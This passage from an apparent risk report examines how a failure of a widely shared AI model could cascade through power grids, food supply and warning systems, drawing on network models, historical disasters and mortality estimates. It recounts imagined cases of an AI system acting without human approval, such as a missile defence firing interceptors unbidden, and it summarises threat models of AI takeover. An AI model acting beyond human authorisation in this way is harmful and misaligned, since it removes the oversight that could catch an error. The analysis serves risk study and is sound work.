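A failure in one network can cause failures in another, which then make the first failure worse. Scienceline's *Catastrophic cascades* (2011) describes how a single tree knocked out a power line from Switzerland to Italy on 28 September 2003, starting a chain of failures that left 56 million people without electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) reports that the loss of power stations disabled part of the communication network that helped control the grid, which disabled more power stations.

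The researchers built a mathematical model of such cascades. It has two networks, here called the grid and the communication network, with the same number of sites. Each power station needs one particular communication site, and that site needs the same power station. Within each network, random links join the sites. The cascade then runs as follows:

1. A random share of the power stations fails.
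2. Every communication site that needed one of those stations fails too.
3. Some surviving sites have lost their links to the main body of their network. They also fail, because a small isolated fragment can't work by itself.
4. Their partners in the other network fail, which cuts off more sites, and so on until the failures stop.

Let p be the share of power stations that survive the initial failure, and k the average number of links per site. Both networks collapse completely if p is below 2.4554/k, whereas a network that depends on no other collapses only if p is below 1/k. The table applies the researchers' equations to networks with four links per site.

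| Power stations lost at the start | Sites working at the end, if the grid needs no other network | Sites working at the end, if the two networks need each other |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

A grid that doesn't depend on other networks degrades gradually as stations fail. When networks depend on each other, losing 38% of the stations leaves more than a third of the sites working, but losing 39% leaves none. Operators who had come through several smaller shocks would have little warning that the next one would cause a total failure.

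Highly connected sites help a single network survive random failures because they hold many other sites together. They become a weakness when two networks depend on each other, because a highly connected site may rely on a poorly connected one. A city's main substation, for example, could go down because a minor telephone exchange had lost its only link.

A shared AI model could cause a large initial failure. Independent faults would almost never disable 39% of a country's power stations on the same day, but one bad update could if that many stations depended on the same model. The cascade could then spread through power lines and telephone cables without any further AI failure.

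Real networks are less fragile than these equations imply. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, point out that a power station that loses its communications keeps running under local automatic control. Control sites usually have batteries, and grid operators run their own communication networks instead of relying on the public internet. Communications also let operators stop a cascade by quickly cutting demand or generation in the right places.

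One study simulated a power grid based on Poland's, with 2,383 sites. Connecting the grid more closely to its communication network made it more fragile if power stations failed as soon as their communications did. Closer connection made the grid more robust if communications always kept working, and also under an intermediate assumption that communication sites were more likely to fail the worse the local blackout became. An AI model that helped operators balance the grid might similarly prevent many ordinary blackouts while adding a small chance of a very large one.

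Buldyrev's team also left out repair. In their calculation a failed site stays failed, so "collapse" describes the hours after a shock, not the following decades. Danziger and Barabási's equations include repair, and in them a collapse can be permanent if each network needs the other for repairs. But in the earlier example of a storm that disabled 60% of both networks, the networks still recovered slowly when crews could work at a tenth of their normal speed without the other network. Italy had its power back within a day. Korkali and colleagues note that communication failures reportedly slowed the restoration, which is different from spreading the blackout further. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) notes that disrupted transport can also prolong power cuts after large disasters.

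Cascades therefore seem more likely to make failures larger and longer than to make them permanent. The main exception is a cascade that breaks equipment. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) imagine a power company whose software varies the company's output from minute to minute during a heat wave to profit from high prices. The software doesn't account for wear, and in the fifth week dozens of turbines fail, which turning off the software would not repair.

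Large transformers are especially slow to replace because manufacturers often build them to order, and each takes 12 to 24 months to make (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023, *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*). If a country lost 200 of them and manufacturers could supply 40 a year, the last replacement would arrive after five years. The electricity shortage would be very long but would not last decades, and operators could restore power to the most important places first.

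### A failure during another crisis

A country that could manage without its AI model in an ordinary week might not manage during a war or an epidemic. If the failure and the crisis are unrelated, they rarely coincide. Suppose a serious simultaneous failure happens once every ten years and lasts three days, and a severe storm emergency happens once every ten years and lasts 30 days. They overlap if the failure starts during the emergency or up to three days before it. The yearly chance of an overlap is 0.1 × 0.1 × 33/365, or about 0.0009, which is about once in 1,100 years.

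Longer crises are more likely to overlap with a failure. If an epidemic occurs once every 50 years and lasts two years, a failure should coincide with an epidemic about once in 250 years. That is still rare, though perhaps not rare enough to ignore if the combination could be catastrophic.

These figures change greatly if the crisis causes the failure. Arnold and Toner describe an imaginary chemical plant whose control system has learned from millions of hours of normal operation. A windstorm damages several sensors, the system continues to report that the vents can safely stay open, and a cloud of chlorine drifts towards the city. If half of all severe storms triggered such a fault in a shared model, a storm and a fault would coincide once every 20 years, 55 times as often as by chance.

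An attacker who has found a shared weakness can also wait for a crisis before exploiting it, and a government that starts a war can time the failure to coincide with it. A government might even cause the failure without an attack, by cutting off access to a model. The US order of June 2026 cut off foreign users of Fable 5 on security grounds. In a war, a government might well give similar orders about more models, and hospitals abroad could lose access to them just as casualties arrived.

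Two crises can also share a cause. Two hurricanes hit Puerto Rico within two weeks in September 2017 because both came in the same hurricane season. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* reports that Irma killed three people and did $1 billion of damage, and that Maria then struck the already weakened island.

When two shocks coincide, their combined effect can be much greater than the sum of their separate effects. In the model of two networks with four links per site, losing 20% of the power stations leaves most sites working. If a storm disables 20% and an AI failure disables a different 20% on the same day, no site works. Emergency stocks and spare staff are also limited, and the first crisis may have used them up.

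In an epidemic, a short failure can have effects that continue after it ends. Suppose health officials use a model to trace the contacts of infected people, which keeps the number of cases steady. The model then fails for two weeks, and cases double every four days until it returns. By then there are about 11 times as many cases (2^3.5). Restoring the model does not reduce them, and the officials may no longer be able to trace so many contacts. They could still regain control with other measures, such as closing schools, but only later and after many more deaths.

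### An irreversible decision based on a false output

A model's failure could be brief and still cause lasting harm if it led people to do something they could not undo. The best-known near miss of this kind involved a Soviet satellite early-warning system rather than an AI model. On 26 September 1983, the system falsely reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real.

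Petrov reported the alarm as false. He thought a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches. Petrov could not have launched missiles himself, and his superiors might also have waited for the radars, so nobody knows how close the world came to war. But if they had retaliated, correcting the software the next day would not have undone the damage.

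Petrov could doubt the warning because he had other evidence and his own idea of what an attack would look like. Using one model throughout a warning system could remove both protections. If its copies read the satellite images, interpreted the radar signals and wrote the summary for commanders, all three might report the same false attack. An officer who had seen the system give correct reports for ten years would also have less reason to question it.

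Arnold and Toner imagine a similar mistake with no officer in Petrov's position. An American missile defence system misclassifies an unusual glare over the Bering Strait as missile launches and fires interceptors without human approval. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a strike. Their radar has correctly detected real missiles, so checking it for faults would not reveal the mistake. The story is fictional and meant to show how such an accident might happen, not how likely it is.

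More information does not always help either. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and confused the operators further. Petrov's instruments also disagreed, but he had good reason to trust the radars more than the new satellites. A backup instrument is most useful if people have decided in advance which instrument to believe when they disagree.

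For most decisions, waiting is an easy way to protect against a model's error. If a shared model wrongly reported a contagious disease in thousands of cattle herds, vets could repeat some of the tests before farmers slaughtered the animals. Even if they did not, farmers could breed new herds within years. A missile warning leaves much less time to check, because a missile can travel between continents in about half an hour. A false output is therefore most dangerous when a decision is both urgent and impossible to reverse. Few decisions are like that, but a nuclear launch is one, and it could cause a lasting catastrophe even if the model was wrong for only ten minutes.

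This risk depends on how much authority a few governments give to automated warnings, and on whether their different sources of warning rely on the same model. It can exist even if no hospital or power company depends on a model.

### Two crop failures

Crop diseases have no goals in the ordinary sense, but they can quickly destroy a harvest if most of the plants share a weakness. Two such failures, in Ireland from 1845 and the United States in 1970, had very different effects.

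Farmers grow potatoes from pieces of other potatoes, so plants of one variety are practically copies of each other. In the 1840s, many poor Irish families grew a variety called the Lumper, and about three million people ate little except potatoes. A blight new to Ireland destroyed perhaps a third of the crop in 1845 and most of it in 1846. About a million people died in the following years, and at least another million emigrated.

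In 1970, more than 80% of American hybrid corn had the same inherited trait, which made the plants' male flowers sterile. Seed companies had adopted the trait so that they no longer had to pay people to remove the flowers when crossing two varieties. It also made the corn vulnerable to a new strain of a leaf fungus, which destroyed about 15% of the national crop.

| | Ireland, from 1845 | United States, 1970 |
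|---|---|---|
| Shared weakness | Widely grown potato variety with nearly identical plants | One inherited trait in most of the corn |
| Loss | Most of the crop in the second year | About 15% of the crop |
| Alternative food | Little that the poor could afford | Plentiful, since most of the corn fed animals |
| Clean replacement | No reliably resistant variety | Older seed without the trait |
| Knowledge of the cause | Scientists disagreed for years | Scientists identified it quickly |
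| Result | About a million deaths | Higher prices, but no famine |

The seed companies went back to growing corn without the trait and removing the flowers by hand. They grew extra seed in warmer places over the winter. They could not replace all the vulnerable seed by the spring of 1971, but losses that year were much smaller, partly because the weather suited the fungus less. By 1972 the problem was largely over.

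Two cases 125 years apart differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. But the same potato blight also struck Belgium, the Netherlands and Prussia, and killed far fewer people there, probably in large part because the poor ate more grain. This suggests that dependence on the potato mattered more than the disease. Government decisions also mattered, since Ireland kept exporting grain and cattle during the famine and official relief was far too small for the number of people who could not afford food.

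The Irish also ran short of the means to start again. The blight did little damage in 1847, but the harvest was still small because hungry families had eaten potatoes they would otherwise have planted. An organisation might similarly lose its ability to recover if the few people who could still work without its AI model resigned from exhaustion during a long outage.

The American case fits the recoverability argument better. An older version without the fault still existed, people still knew the manual method, and the country could rely on the rest of its food supply until there was enough seed. An AI developer that keeps an older model without the fault is in a similar position, although it too would need time to supply everyone.

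Ireland's potato blight shows that a temporary failure can cause lasting loss, at least in one country. The deaths, evictions and emigration that followed changed the country, so people kept leaving for generations after potatoes were growing well again. More than eight million people lived on the island in 1841 and only about seven million live there today, although they are much richer.

### How many people might die

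Puerto Rico after Hurricanes Irma and Maria roughly shows what happens when a modern society loses many services for months. *Many old people taking care of old people*, a study of older residents' experiences, reports that the hurricanes severely damaged the power grid, roads, communications, and food and health services. Power cuts were frequent, and recovery took up to six months, or much longer in some rural areas.

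The first official death toll was 64. The government then commissioned George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*. Researchers used records from 2010 to August 2017 to estimate how many people would have died without the hurricane, and subtracted this from the number who did die. They found 2,975 additional deaths between September 2017 and February 2018, with an uncertainty range of 2,658 to 3,290, which means the first count had missed about 98% of them.

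The estimate of excess deaths from Hurricane Maria depends on how many people were still in Puerto Rico. The population fell by about 8%, from 3.33 million to 3.05 million, as people left after the hurricane. A smaller population should have fewer deaths, so a death count that matched earlier years would still include excess deaths. In *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (2018), Santos-Burgoa and colleagues report only 1,191 excess deaths if they ignore this migration.

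The central estimate of 2,975 deaths among 3.33 million people is about nine in every 10,000. At that rate, a world of 8.3 billion people would have about 7.4 million additional deaths in six months, about a quarter more than the number normally expected. The estimate that ignores migration would give 3 million. A Harvard survey's estimate of 4,645 deaths would give 11.6 million, but Carlos Santos-Burgoa said in GW Today's *GW Researchers* that the survey's analysis did not properly account for differences in household size.

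The figure of 7.4 million could easily be too high. A hurricane floods houses and blocks roads, which an AI failure does not do. Many countries use little AI in critical services, and some of them are used to long power cuts. The comparison also assumes that an AI failure would shut down as many services as the hurricane did, for as long, in every country. This is an extreme assumption, and there is no evidence that any country now depends on AI that heavily.

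But the figure could also be too low. Puerto Rico has about 0.04% of the world's population, so the rest of the world could send food, fuel and engineers, and about 280,000 people could move away. In a global failure, there might be nowhere better to go. The study also stopped counting deaths in February 2018, when the risk of death was still higher than normal in the poorest areas and among older men.

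The hurricane may also have caused deaths outside Puerto Rico. The University of Toronto's *New study shows higher death toll among Puerto Ricans following Hurricane Maria* reports 514 additional deaths among people of Puerto Rican origin in the mainland United States over six months. If the hurricane caused all of them, adding them would raise the world figure to 8.7 million.

At the central rate, deaths would reach ten million in about eight months, the point at which Bostrom and Cirkovic clearly count a disaster as a global catastrophe. Even that many deaths would not necessarily make the catastrophe a lasting one. The world's population grows by about 70 million a year, so it would return to its earlier size within a few months, although nobody can replace the people who died. To cause a lasting catastrophe, the failure would have to kill far more people or destroy much of what the survivors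 needed.

### Losing infrastructure everywhere

The most likely way for deaths to rise far above the Puerto Rican rate is a loss of food. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated what would happen to harvests if the world's electricity supply failed and industry stopped. They used data from farms around the world to estimate how much yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat depend on machinery, fertiliser, pesticides and irrigation, and then reduced those inputs in their model.

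In the first year, while farmers could ration their remaining stocks, yields fell by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. After the stocks ran out, yields fell by 35% to 48%. The four crops supply about 57% of the calories people eat, so a 40% fall would remove about 23% of the total. People could replace part of this by eating corn and soybeans that now go to animals, but they would have to transport food without the usual fuel.

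Some parts of Europe, the Americas, India, China and Indonesia could lose up to 75% of their yields, but most African countries would lose much less because their farms use fewer industrial inputs. The researchers probably underestimated the total loss because they had too little data to include the effect of losing improved crop varieties, but they also deliberately modelled a worst case.

The usual candidates for such a collapse are solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, coordinated cyberattacks and a pandemic so deadly that people stop going to work. An attack through a weakness in an AI model that ran many power grids would be a kind of coordinated cyberattack. For this estimate to apply to an ordinary outage of the model, the outage would have to stop the grids and keep them down for about a year. If operators could restart them by hand within a week, crop yields would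 hardly change.

Preparation is expensive but possible. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* estimates that protecting the grid against solar storms and high-altitude nuclear explosions would cost roughly $20 billion in the US and about $100 billion worldwide. Protection against cyberattacks would cost more. According to the paper, storing years of food is too expensive to compete with other measures. It also recommends a backup plan in case protection fails.

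*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on which places could best withstand a global catastrophe. It found that no place was resilient to every kind, though Australia did well in the widest range. Isolation, growing enough food, good government and decentralisation all helped, but they can conflict. An isolated island is easier to protect from a pandemic but harder to supply with electrical transformers. A country that grows enough food could still lose its harvest if its farms relied on the same AI model as farms elsewhere and that model failed.

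### Smaller harms that add up

Some researchers expect catastrophe to come from many harms together. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which disinformation is widespread, household devices are attacked, surveillance is pervasive and nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 are gone.

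A simultaneous AI failure could be one of several disruptions that weaken a society, or the one that finally causes its collapse. Harm accumulates when people can't fully recover from one shock before the next. Suppose each failure uses up 10% of a country's original emergency reserves, and the country can rebuild 5% a year. With one failure every three years, it always recovers in time. With one failure a year, it loses a net 5% a year and has half of its reserves left after ten years. A failure it could have handled at the start may then overwhelm it.

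*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering how AI's harms might make each other worse. A "polycrisis" is a set of crises whose combined harm is greater than the sum of their separate harms. Cyberattacks, unemployment and disinformation could each use up the money, attention and trust that people need to deal with the others. At its worst, for example, Covid-19 left Britain's health system with little spare capacity. Bales also notes that AI could make fewer mistakes than people but cause larger accidents, because many connected systems would rely on it.

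Bales assumes that AI agents will not have unlimited ambitions, so the argument is more relevant to models without goals than most work on existential risk is. But in all three of its main routes to existential catastrophe, the loss would last because someone or something keeps hold of power. A few people or countries could gain extreme control, society could hand most decisions to AI systems and be unable to take them back, or a weakened society could fail to stop an AI takeover.

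A simultaneous failure would not by itself create such a ruler, but one could emerge, for instance, if a government took emergency powers during a long failure and never gave them up. Bales also mentions that a society with less capacity to respond would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war. Kasirzadeh and Bales both aim to show that such a collapse is plausible enough to investigate, and neither estimates its probability. Their scenarios are hard to test because almost any crisis could count as part of the build-up.

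Arnold and Toner make a more modest claim. They expect accidents to become more common and more harmful as AI spreads into hospitals, power plants and weapons, partly because organisations may keep faulty models for decades, just as some still use programs written in COBOL, a language from 1960. They recommend that governments share information about accidents and near misses, fund safety research, develop tests and cooperate across borders. Most of the accidents they imagine harm a company or a city, and only the false missile warning could plausibly do lasting harm to the whole world.

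### The record of recovery

Societies have recovered from much worse losses than any AI failure has caused. West Germany and Japan regained their pre-war output within about a decade of 1945, even though bombing had destroyed many of their cities. The attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed much of the internet infrastructure in downtown Manhattan, including an exchange point that handled 70% of transatlantic traffic, but according to *Modeling social resilience* (2023), worldwide internet routing returned to normal within a few hours.

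These recoveries depended on people who could organise repairs. Jehn and colleagues found some evidence that political adaptation and a lack of infighting helped the Byzantine Empire recover from plague in the sixth century. High inequality appears to have made past societies more vulnerable. This evidence comes from very different periods, so it is a better guide to which countries might cope well than to whether a modern economy could recover from a global shutdown.

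The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in about five years, and the population took roughly two centuries to recover. Its limited geographical reach may be the only reason not to count it as a "lasting catastrophe" in the strict sense. But European states, languages and churches survived, and in many places the remaining workers earned more than before.

Earlier recoveries are less reassuring today because the population is much larger and a smaller share of people can feed themselves. In 1800 there were about a billion people, most of them farmers who could feed themselves when cities or governments collapsed. Today's 8.3 billion could not all live by the same methods, so older methods are a good backup for a hospital but a poor one for the entire food supply. People would face that problem only if an AI failure disabled industry for a long time.

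Past disasters also differed in that they left some places unharmed. American factories were intact in 1945, and Puerto Rico received help from the mainland. After a global AI failure, help would have to come from countries and companies that used a different model or none. Poorer countries, which may adopt AI more slowly, could become important suppliers of food and labour, as Moersdorf and colleagues' results for Africa suggest. They would be less able to help as they adopted the same model.
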